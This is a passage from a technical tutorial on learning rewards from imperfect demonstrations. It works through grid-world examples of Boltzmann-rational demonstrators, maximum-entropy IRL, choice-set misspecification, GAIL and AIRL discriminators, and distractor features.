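| Missing option | Cannot move up | 100% |

Four of these demonstrators always take the short route, and so would a faultless one if h were below 2/3. A learner that sees only the routes cannot distinguish these five cases. The experimenter should therefore store the fault, its strength and the demonstrator's identity with every recording, even if the learner never sees them.

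### Simulating the faults

Random slips are the easiest fault to produce. At each move, the program has a fixed probability of replacing the planned action with a random one. Slips are equally likely beside a hazard and in the open, so the slips themselves carry no information about h. The experimenter must also decide whether the demonstrator's planner accounts for slips. If it does, the demonstrator will keep away from hazards, and the distance it keeps is evidence of how bad they are. If it doesn't, the demonstrator will walk right beside them and sometimes slip into them.

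A consistent bias makes the demonstrator wrong in the same way every time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) produces several biases by altering value iteration. Its short-sighted demonstrator plans only a few moves ahead, so it goes to a small reward nearby and never considers a larger one further off. Its overconfident demonstrator plans as if the most likely outcome of each move were even more likely, so it takes the shortest path past dangerous squares. Its underconfident demonstrator takes long detours around those squares.

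Two more of their demonstrators discount future rewards hyperbolically, so their preference between two rewards can flip as the nearer one approaches. The naive version doesn't foresee the flip and stops at a small reward on its way to a large one. The sophisticated version foresees it and takes a longer, more dangerous path to avoid being tempted by the small reward. A learner that doesn't model this bias could easily infer from that path that the demonstrator is indifferent to danger.

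Ordinary discounting alone creates a bias on the short-detour grid. A demonstrator that discounts by 0.8 per move values the short route at −0.27 and the safe route at −0.41, because the detour delays the goal by two moves. It therefore crosses the hazards every time, although the safe route has the higher undiscounted return.

To simulate unseen hazards, the program plans with h = 0 and the experimenter scores the resulting routes with the true h. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) extends this to any set of features by giving each feature its own noise parameter. In its GridRobot domain, this parameter is 50 for a feature the demonstrator attends to and 0 for one it ignores. The researchers generate 20 demonstrations for every combination of attended and ignored features.

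Demonstrations of mixed skill can come from different people or from one person who is improving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models the second case with a demonstrator that chooses noisily according to its current estimate of the reward. The total error of those estimates grows more slowly than the number of steps, so later demonstrations tend to be more informative than earlier ones. A learner that ignores the order of the demonstrations cannot use this difference.

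### Noisy choice and maximum-entropy IRL

A noisy demonstrator favours better routes without always taking the best. The standard model makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(β × return):

P(route) = exp(β × return of that route) ÷ sum of exp(β × return) over all available routes.

When β is 0, every route is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best route approaches 1. Researchers call such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational. Many papers apply the formula to single moves instead of whole routes, including *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026). In that version, the move's Q-value replaces the route's return. The Q-value is the expected return from making that move and acting optimally afterwards.

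With two routes, only the difference between their returns matters. On the short-detour grid the safe route returns 3h − 2 more than the short one, so

P(short) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β(3h − 2))).

For h = 1 and β = 1 this is 1 ÷ (1 + e), or 27%.

Maximum-entropy IRL reverses the calculation, taking β as given and finding the reward that makes the recorded routes most probable. If 27% of those routes are short and β is 1, then 3h − 2 must equal ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), which is about 1, so h is about 1.

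On a larger grid, a program finds h by small adjustments. It raises h when the current reward predicts more hazard entries per episode than the recordings contain, and lowers h when the reward predicts fewer. It stops when the two counts match, here at 3 × 0.27 = 0.81 entries per episode.

The method's name comes from another way of deriving the formula. Many distributions over routes have the same average numbers of moves, hazard entries and arrivals as the demonstrations. The exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that choosing it is equivalent to modelling the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. The method therefore still makes a specific assumption about the demonstrator's mistakes, which is that more serious ones are rarer.

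Where that assumption holds, mistakes show how far h is above 2/3, which perfect demonstrations can't. With β = 1, the share of short routes falls from 27% at h = 1 to 1.8% at h = 2 and 0.09% at h = 3, so the frequency of crossings measures how severe the hazard is.

This source of evidence soon dries up, though. At h = 3 the demonstrator crosses about once in 1,100 episodes. Ten episodes contain no crossing at all with probability 4% if h = 1 and 83% if h = 2, so ten clean recordings are good evidence against h = 1 but barely distinguish 2 from 100. With no crossings in the data, the likelihood keeps rising as h rises, and the learner's answer depends on whatever limit or prior the experimenter gave it. (Extra episodes don't help at all with places the demonstrator never visits, which is the difficulty in DERAIL's InitShift task, the tree with two choices.)

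*Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft (Perdikis, 2023), tests the method on a small scale with other kinds of mistake. It used a five-by-five grid with no hazards, and each setting had 100 runs of 200 demonstrations each. When every move had some chance of being random, the learned reward led to the goal in all runs when that chance was below 0.7, and in 83 of 100 runs when it was 0.8. The learned reward also led to the goal when the demonstrator made a wrong move half the time in up to 80% of the demonstrations.

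A fixed bias did more damage than independent slips. Perdikis picked state-action pairs at random, set each one's probability to a quarter, rescaled the probabilities to form a valid policy, and used that policy for all 200 demonstrations. Some runs failed to reach the goal even when each pair had only a 5% chance of distortion. Independent slips presumably average out over 200 demonstrations, whereas a distortion present in all of them looks to the learner like part of the goal. The grid had no hazards, so the experiment didn't test whether the learner would misjudge danger in the same way.

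The portal experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows the same weakness with a group. In one version, each demonstrator knows a different one of the 20 portals and no others, so none is skilled, but all twenty together know every portal. The researchers measured the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, which should be zero. For maximum-entropy IRL, it was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with twenty. Nineteen of the twenty ignore any given portal, and the method infers the demonstrators' goals from what most of them do.

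Another method, which requires only that no demonstrator falls short by more than a stated amount, improved from 0.389 to 0.043. It had the advantage of being given that amount. When each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, maximum-entropy IRL did improve, from 0.594 to 0.330, but the other method reached 0.002. Adding demonstrators therefore helps most when the learner has some way of distinguishing a demonstrator's ignorance from its preferences.

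### Three explanations for the same recordings

Suppose 27% of a large set of recordings from the short-detour grid show the short route. Here are three explanations, with what each predicts on the long-detour grid, where the wall makes the safe route four moves longer than the short one:

| Explanation | Short-detour grid | Long-detour grid |
|---|---|---|
| Mild hazards, moderate noise: h = 1, β = 1 | 27% | 73% |
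| Worse hazards, more noise: h = 2, β = 0.25 | 27% | 38% |
| Catastrophic hazards, partial blindness: h = 100, and 27% of demonstrators don't see the hazards | 27% | 27% |

On the short-detour grid, the safe route is better by 1 when h = 1 and by 4 when h = 2. β is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so β times the difference is 1 in both, and the noisy-choice formula gives the same percentage. In the last explanation, every demonstrator takes the route that looks best to it, so the ones that cross are exactly those that don't see the hazards.

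On the long-detour grid, the safe route's advantage is 3h − 4. When h = 1, the advantage is −1, so most demonstrators cross. When h = 2, the advantage is 2. Multiplying it by β = 0.25 reduces it to 0.5, so 38% of the demonstrators with that β cross. Among the rest, still only the blind demonstrators cross.

A learner that assumes β = 1 infers h = 1 from the short-detour recordings in all three cases, and then crosses the hazards on the long-detour grid. If the true h is 1, that is the best route. If it is 2, the crossing returns 0 instead of the detour's 2, for a regret of 2. If it is 100, the crossing returns −294, for a regret of 296. The learner fits its data equally well in all three cases, so a good fit does not rule out a large regret.

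An error in β is harmless if the learner can rescale the whole reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a demonstrator whose noise level differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like one with the assumed noise level and a rescaled reward. If the true values are h = 1 and β = 1 but the learner assumes β = 0.25, it can multiply every reward by four, to −4 per move, −4 more per hazard and 40 for the goal, which leaves every best route unchanged. But experimenters often fix part of the reward in advance. If they fix a move at −1 and the goal at 10, the learner can adjust only the hazard penalty, and it infers that h = 2.

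Recordings from the long-detour grid would separate the explanations. A few dozen are enough to tell 73% from the other two, but telling 38% from 27% takes about 200, with a 5% chance of error either way. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a general procedure, in which the learner repeatedly gets a demonstration in whichever environment should reveal most about the reward. Its experiments vary only the starting state, but the method also allows changes to the movement rules.

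One extra layout won't distinguish every kind of faulty demonstrator. Very noisy demonstrators with h = 34 and β = 0.01 take the short route in 27% of episodes on both grids, as the partly blind group does. Removing two of the three hazards from the short-detour grid distinguishes the two groups, because the noisy demonstrators then take the short route in 42% of episodes and the partly blind group still takes it in 27%.

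Several episodes from each demonstrator also help the experimenter tell noise from blindness in the original grid. A noisy demonstrator who crossed once has a 27% chance of crossing next time, while a blind one crosses every time. Pooling the recordings without names removes this evidence.

Harmless mistakes also help, because their effect on the return is known. Moving left at the start wastes one move and lowers the return by 1, whatever h is. In the move-by-move model, a demonstrator moves left exp(−β) times as often as it moves up, which is 37 times for every 100 moves up if β = 1, and 78 if β = 0.25. Demonstrators who always take the route that looks best never move left there. The two-route example left out this evidence, but ordinary recordings contain it, and an experimenter can use it to estimate β before inferring the hazard penalty.

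### Options the demonstrator never had

The noisy-choice formula divides by a sum over the available routes, so the learner also needs the correct set of routes. If a demonstrator can't move up, for example, it can only take the short route. A learner with β = 1 that treats both routes as available gives this choice a probability of 27% if h = 1 and 88% if h = 0, so it raises the odds that hazards are harmless by a factor of about 3.3. A learner that includes only the short route gives it a probability of 100% in both cases, so the odds correctly stay the same.

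In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study learners that assume the wrong choice set, which is the set of available options. In their example, a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

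The experiment uses four 20-by-20 grids whose squares have lava levels from 0 to 1. The agent starts in the upper-left corner and can move in eight directions. The episode ends at the goal in the lower-right corner or after 35 steps. The learner is given the goal's value of 2 but must infer the weights on lava and on staying alive for another step. A simulated demonstrator picks the best route in its choice set, and the learner updates its beliefs as if the demonstrator had chosen from a different set.

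Freedman and colleagues drew 24 pairs of choice sets at random for each class of error. They measured regret against a learner that knew the right choice set, so negative regret means that the error helped.

| Did the demonstrator have the best route? | Error in the learner's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some of the demonstrator's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes options the demonstrator lacked | −0.04 |
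| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes options the demonstrator lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, because the learner's beliefs often changed too little to alter its route. The worst class had a high average because of a few trials with large regret, the largest being 24.7. With only 24 trials in each class, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

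The 0.04 and −0.04 are exact opposites because the demonstrator in those two classes would choose the same route from either set. Exchanging the sets therefore swaps the misinformed and well-informed learners, which turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero whenever the demonstrator's choice is the same from either set and both arrangements are equally likely.

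The disastrous errors occur when the demonstrator's choice is the worst of the options the learner considers. In one example, the demonstrator could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The other routes the learner considered were all shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the demonstrator wanted long routes with plenty of lava, the opposite of its real preferences.

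The short-detour grid shows how a missing bad option does this. A demonstrator that can't move up takes the short route over one that doubles back and enters hazards five times in six moves. If the learner's set contains only the short and safe routes, the best-fitting h falls without limit, because making hazards more attractive always explains the choice better. If the set also includes the route that doubles back, the best-fitting h is about −0.08, because a demonstrator strongly attracted to hazards would have doubled back.

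A further experiment used a more natural restriction: the demonstrator considered only routes ending at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. The best such route was long and crossed lava. The learner assumed that the demonstrator had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. Wrongly including this single route led to a regret of 0.666.

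Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards assuming a large choice set. *I Know What You Meant* argues for erring towards a small one, with a proof that underestimating the set has the better worst case. The two recommendations conflict less if good and bad routes are treated separately. When it is unclear whether the demonstrator had a good route available, leaving it out is safer, because assuming a route the demonstrator never had creates false preferences. Doubtful bad routes are safer to include, since omitting those the demonstrator did reject removes evidence that constrains the inference. A grid experimenter knows the true set and can give it to the learner, or alter it deliberately to see how much the learner depends on it.

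### How accurate the model of the demonstrator must be

Nobody has a perfect model of a human demonstrator, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. They measure the model's error in both by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

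The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any model the learner might assume, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, in every state and for every reward, but who causes the squared error in the inferred reward to exceed half the largest possible value. Every recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

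The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. With continuous actions, each of those actions can become the most likely without noticeably changing the overall distribution. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice. On a grid with four moves, this construction doesn't work in the same form, because making one move much more likely changes the distribution substantially.

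The encouraging theorem requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning it curves downwards by at least some constant c everywhere. Roughly, once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The theorem also requires that perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's behaviour would identify the reward. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the model's average KL divergence from the demonstrator, so improving the model tightens the bound.

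The strength of the guarantee depends on c. For the two-route model with β = 1, c is about 0.16 if h ranges from 0 to 2, which makes the multiplier 2/c about 13. If h can be as high as 3, the multiplier is about 240. Serious hazards make crossings so rare that the probabilities hardly change with h, so a slight error in the model can allow a large error in severity.

The bound also compares the model with the demonstrator at the true reward, which the learner doesn't have. In the example with h = 100 and partial blindness, a noisy-choice model with β = 1 fits the recordings perfectly at h = 1. At h = 100 it predicts that crossings almost never happen, and its KL divergence from the demonstrators is about 80. The theorem therefore allows a huge error in the reward, but the learner can't detect it from the short-detour recordings.

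Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a learner's model of the demonstrator affect the reward it infers. They used three grids with lava that traps the agent, a distant goal worth more than 1, and a closer waypoint that is worth 1 and also ends the journey. The learner had to infer the goal's exact value. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. One demonstrator underestimated this chance and headed for the goal when stopping at the waypoint was safer. Another was short-sighted and chose the waypoint too often. The learner's model treated both as noisy but otherwise sound planners. As the biases grew, the error in the inferred goal value rose less than proportionally with the model's divergence from the demonstrator, and small divergences gave small errors.

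The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires engines to land a craft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The simulated demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to fly. Ten people also played a version with simplified controls. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers shifted its model of the player, step by step, from near-optimal play towards a clone of the human players.

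These results are encouraging for biases of this type, but each task had only one unknown reward parameter, and the grid experiments used exact occupancies instead of a finite sample. Neither condition holds when a learner must infer several weights from a few dozen episodes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that, even with unlimited data, the noisy-choice model is guaranteed to lead to the best policies only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often. The short-sighted demonstrator who always crosses the hazards does not meet this requirement.

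### Separating bias from reward

A learner might avoid choosing a model by inferring the demonstrator's biases together with its reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine both. The paper divides a demonstrator into a reward and a planner, which is any rule, including its biases, for turning a reward into a policy. If any planner is allowed, every reward is compatible with every behaviour.

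A demonstrator that always follows the safe route may be planning perfectly with h = 1. It may also be planning as badly as possible for the reversed reward, in which moves and hazards are good and the goal is bad, or it may have no preferences and follow the route out of habit.

Extra layouts can't rule out the reversed version, because a planner that perfectly maximizes a reward and a planner that perfectly minimizes the negative of that reward act identically in every layout. The long-detour grid could separate the three explanations of the 27% only because each one already included a description of how its demonstrators plan.

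The simplest explanation of a demonstrator's policy is not necessarily the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a planner paired with a reward, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both. Any correct pair can generate the demonstrator's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into a trivial pair, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. The trivial pair is therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the program's length.

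The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. They also argue, informally, that a realistic account of a person is much longer than the trivial ones, because human biases involve so much detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate compared with wine. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what the demonstrator might want or what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and conclude that no amount of observation can supply them.

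Shah and colleagues tested how much two such assumptions help. One is that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks and can study how the demonstrator plans in them. The other is that the demonstrator plans almost optimally. In both cases, a neural network learns to imitate the demonstrator's planning, and the learner then adjusts the reward until the network reproduces the observed behaviour.

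The tests used 8,000 demonstrator policies and random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that gave or took away reward. The demonstrators had the biases described above or no bias, with and without added noise. The score was the return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum return.

Learning the bias from 7,000 policies with known rewards scored 89.5% on average. Starting the network from optimal planning and then training it jointly with the reward scored 86.4%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% under an assumption of noisy choice and 67.0% under an assumption of optimal planning. Joint training without the optimal start scored 2.6%, as one would expect if the method cannot distinguish a reward from its negative.

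When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues consider this loss from using a network larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Over all their demonstrators, though, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, well below the learned planners, so it is the better choice only when its assumptions are roughly right.

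Schwarzer and colleagues later removed the handicap by training a network to infer a demonstrator's reward directly from its policy. After training on 5,000 policies paired with known rewards, the network scored close to the maximum on the same benchmark and matched or beat the earlier method for every type of demonstrator.

Such a learner needs examples from demonstrators with the same faults it will face later. An experimenter can generate any number of these in a grid world, but each one gives the learner information about how a fault and a reward combine to produce behaviour. To test whether the learner can cope with an unfamiliar fault, the experimenter has to leave that fault out of the training examples, just as held-out grids are left out of the demonstrations.

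## What a discriminator learns from the demonstrations

Maximum-entropy IRL needs a model of the demonstrator's mistakes, and the networks that learn such a model need thousands of example policies, most of them with known rewards. GAIL, the adversarial method from 2016, needs neither the model nor the example policies. It trains the learner until the discriminator can't distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, so GAIL can't separate what the demonstrator wanted from what the demonstrator happened to do often.

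### One round of GAIL

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the training loop that GAIL shares with its relatives. It amounts to this:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it visits.
2. Train the discriminator on these recordings and the demonstrations. Its output, D, lies between 0 and 1. Here, a D near 1 means "demonstrator" and a D near 0 means "learner", although some papers use the opposite convention.
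3. Turn D into a reward for each state and action the learner visited.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning so that it collects more of this reward.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise the average of log D over the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's behaviour. Rawat and Rust set out the full objective, which also gives the policy a bonus for randomness. The method needs only samples of behaviour, so it works even when the movement rules are unknown.

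The best discriminator has a simple formula. Suppose the demonstrator visits a tile d times per episode on average and the learner visits it l times, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of episodes from each. The tile then contributes d log D + l log(1 − D) to the objective. The slope of this expression is d/D − l/(1 − D), which is zero when

D = d ÷ (d + l).

D is therefore the demonstrator's share of all visits to the tile.

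On the short-detour grid, suppose 27% of the demonstrations take the short route and the learner takes it half the time. Each hazard tile gets 0.27 visits per episode from the demonstrator and 0.5 from the learner, so D = 0.27 ÷ 0.77 = 0.35. Each top-row tile gets 0.73 and 0.5, so D = 0.73 ÷ 1.23 = 0.59. Both routes pass through the start and the goal once, so D is 0.5 there. (If the discriminator trained on equal numbers of steps instead of episodes, these figures would shift slightly, for instance to 0.48 at the start.)

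GAIL's usual reward is −log(1 − D), which gives 0.43 on a hazard tile and 0.90 on a top-row tile. Chirra and colleagues list several alternatives, including the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which for the best discriminator equals log(d ÷ l). The log-odds are positive where the demonstrator goes more often than the learner, negative where the demonstrator goes less often, and zero where they match. GAIL's reward is never negative, and rewards that all have one sign can make an agent prolong its episodes or cut them short. The example below uses the log-odds to avoid this effect and adds them up along each route.

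| Learner's share of short routes | D on a hazard tile | D on a top-row tile | Score of short route | Score of safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.59 | −1.85 | 1.89 |
| 27% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.45 | 2.98 | −1.05 |

When the learner crosses the hazards 50% of the time, the safe route scores higher, so the learner starts crossing less often. For a while, the discriminator appears to have learned a penalty for hazards. When the learner's crossing rate reaches 27%, D is 0.5 on every tile it visits and both routes score 0, so the penalty disappears. The learner keeps crossing the hazards 27% of the time, and its average regret when h = 1 is 0.27, the same as a behavioural clone's.

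In the last row, the learner does better than its demonstrator, with an average return of 3.9 at 10%, compared with the demonstrator's 3.73. But the demonstrator now visits the hazards more often than the learner, so the discriminator gives hazards a positive score and training pushes the learner back towards 27%.

Policy updates also have to be small. A learner that fully optimized against the scores in the first row would never cross, and it would then always cross in response to the next discriminator. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano warns that a classifier trained only against the learner's current strategy can cycle with the learner indefinitely. He suggests training it against all the strategies the learner has used so far.

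To find a better way to turn D into reward, Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose and recombine formulas, and judged each formula by how closely the trained policy's behaviour matched the demonstrator's. The winning formula outperformed the standard ones on tasks not used in the search. On the short-detour grid, success by this measure would mean more reliably matching the demonstrator's 27%, without bringing the learner any closer to 0%.

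### Unvisited tiles and dangerous tiles

Flawless demonstrations remove the 27% but create a different ambiguity. Adding a free row above the short-detour grid puts the safe route in the middle of three rows. With h = 1, an optimal demonstrator never enters the hazards, and it never enters the new row either, because climbing to it wastes two moves.

Early in training, the learner visits both the hazards and the harmless tiles in the new row. The demonstrator visits neither, so the discriminator gives them all the same score, D = 0 ÷ (0 + l) = 0, where l is how often the learner visits the tile. On tiles that neither the learner nor the demonstrator visits, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, and the score depends on how the discriminator generalises.

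This matters if an experimenter keeps the discriminator's scores and uses them as a reward in another layout. Suppose visited tiles score 0 and unvisited ones score −5 (software usually keeps the log-odds finite). Adding a wall across the middle of the middle row produces the long-detour grid. The route through the hazards enters three tiles the demonstrator never visited and scores −15, while the route over the top enters five and scores −25. An agent that has to reach the goal and plans with these scores therefore crosses the hazards, whatever the value of h. That route is best if h = 1, but its regret is 296 if h = 100.

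Restricting the discriminator's input to the tile type avoids this error, as it does for IRL, because all free tiles then get the same score.

The difficulty also arises outside small grids. Rawat and Rust report a result by Kang and colleagues (2025) that methods which match occupancy leave action values undetermined wherever the demonstrator doesn't go. They add that occupancy depends on the movement rules, so a reward built from it also depends on the training environment's rules and can fail when those rules change.

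### How AIRL keeps a reward

Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL) changes the discriminator so that something useful remains at the end of training. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem in the 27% row, that GAIL's final discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and so can't serve as a reward. Their discriminator has the form

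D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking action a in state s. The program fills in this probability, and only the function f is learned. The log-odds are then f − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus a bonus for randomness.

D still reaches 0.5 when the learner matches the demonstrator, but now this requires exp(f) to equal the demonstrator's probability for the action, so f retains the information that GAIL loses. On the short-detour grid, f is ln 0.27 = −1.31 for going right at the start and ln 0.73 = −0.31 for going up. The gap of 1 equals the difference in return between the two routes when h = 1 and β = 1.

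This f is still a poor reward elsewhere. After the first move, the demonstrator always continues along its chosen route, so f is 0 for every later move, including those from one hazard to the next. The only penalty is for going right at the start. If the hazards were moved to the top row, an agent planning with this f would go up and walk through all three.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning to S from A gives a reward of 1 and returning from B gives −1, so the best policy is to keep choosing a. A reward of 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b leads to the same behaviour. But if the dynamics later change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the second reward still chooses a, and loses 1 under the first reward on every trip.

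Their remedy is to split f into a reward term and a shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here g depends only on the current state, and Φ is a learned potential like the one in potential-based shaping. Φ is meant to absorb everything that depends on where actions lead, leaving g as a reward that works in other layouts.

With no discounting, the Φ terms cancel along a route except at its two ends. The two routes share both ends, so the difference between their totals of f must come from g alone. Suppose g gives x on each free tile and y on each hazard tile, and the agent collects it on leaving the tile. The short route leaves the start and three hazards, while the safe route leaves the start and five other free tiles. The short route's total is 1 lower, so

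3y − 5x = −1.

The intended reward satisfies the equation, with x = −1 for a move and y = −2 for a move plus the hazard penalty. But x = 0 and y = −1/3 also satisfy it, and an agent maximizing that reward takes the detour on the long-detour grid, where an agent maximizing the intended reward crosses the hazard. If the experimenter fixes x at −1, the equation gives y = −2 and hence the correct penalty, h = 1.

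Maximum-entropy IRL and AIRL reach the same answer from the same data because they share an assumption about mistakes. Partly blind demonstrators would mislead both methods. AIRL can also work from samples, without known movement rules, on problems too large to solve exactly.

### When AIRL recovers the intended reward

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the intended reward up to a constant under several conditions. Both g and the intended reward must depend only on the state, and each action must have only one possible outcome. Training must also reach the best possible f, which finite demonstrations don't guarantee for actions the demonstrator never takes.

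The remaining condition is that the layout must link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one move from the same state, which may be one of the two, or if a chain of such links connects them. A grid can fail this condition. If its cells are coloured like a chessboard, every ordinary move changes colour, so a black cell and a white one are never linked. A learned reward could then add 1 on black cells and subtract 1 on white ones, and these changes would cancel as the agent moves between colours.

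The short-detour grid meets the condition because a move against the outer edge leaves the agent where it is. From the start, the agent can therefore reach the tile above, the hazard on the right or the start itself, which links the two colours. Removing such moves from the list of actions, even just to simplify it, also removes the guarantee.

The leftover constant doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length, but it can if their lengths vary. For example, adding 2 to every reward on the short-detour grid would change the reward for a move from -1 to 1.

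Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The agent started in state 1, and any action taken from state 0 gave a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, up to a constant. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped version of the true reward. Fu and colleagues then changed the movement rules and planned again with each learned reward. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the reward that could depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

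Two larger experiments from 2018 also changed the environment after learning. In the first, the agent had to go around a maze wall on the opposite side from the one it had used in training. In the second, the researchers disabled and shrank the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The table gives mean scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
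|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Older adversarial method that scores whole routes, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, used without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The maze result is close to the best available. The ant learned to turn round and crawl forward on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown, but it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is uneven, because the AIRL agents were trained in the changed environment and GAIL's policy wasn't. Comparing the two versions of AIRL tests the idea more fairly, because they differ only in what the reward may depend on.

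Restricting the reward to depend only on states lowers performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On the standard half-cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The task's own reward presumably depends partly on the actions, which a state-only reward can't take into account.

Later work has mostly clarified how narrow the guarantee is. Rawat and Rust (2026) note that the split is only approximate when outcomes are uncertain. When rewards depend on actions, the split isn't unique, because a change in g can offset a change in Φ. Hanslope and Aitchison's grid has both problems, since moves can go astray and each level of care carries a penalty.

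One solution is to fix some rewards in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set both the reward for stopping and the value of everything after it to zero. This determines Φ, and the reward for reading another instalment follows. A grid experimenter could similarly add an exit with a known reward to every cell, provided the demonstrators sometimes use it.

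### Features that have nothing to do with the task

So far the discriminator's input has been the tile and the action. With richer input, it can tell the learner from the demonstrator by an irrelevant feature, and the learner then pursues the wrong goal or gets no guidance.

Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't work out how to collect one. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained to satisfy it spends its time trying to get stars and may finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human by other means. Christiano proposes changing the demonstrations. The human finds out what distinguishes their play from the learner's, by inspecting the classifier or by experimenting, then plays for the highest score they can get without doing that, in this case without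 collecting stars. The classifier then trains again, and the process repeats. Christiano acknowledges that removing the differences will usually be harder, since a human may find it difficult to move through the game as the learner does.

The problem can get worse as the learner improves. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) explains that, early in training, the discriminator can use either relevant or irrelevant features to tell the learner from the demonstrator, because the learner is obviously incompetent. As the learner becomes competent, only the irrelevant features still separate the two. The reward then becomes uninformative and performance falls.

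In an extreme case on the short-detour grid, the demonstrator's marker is recorded in red and the learner's in blue. If colour is part of the input, the best discriminator outputs D = 1 for every red marker and D = 0 for every blue one. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0 for the learner on both hazards and free tiles.

Żołna and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. When the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, a strengthened version of GAIL did worse at lifting a block. Adding two irrelevant blocks to the table made ordinary GAIL fail at lifting, even though the robot looked the same in the demonstrations as in training. The researchers suggest that discriminators pick up details such as where the distracting objects lie in the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning has no discriminator, and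 it did about as well with the extra blocks as without them, which supports this explanation.

The problem with the extra blocks could also arise when grid layouts are randomised. With only ten demonstrations in ten random layouts, a discriminator could memorise the layouts and ignore the routes. If the learner practises in the same ten layouts, the discriminator can't use the layout to tell demonstrations from the learner's attempts. The held-out grids can still be different.

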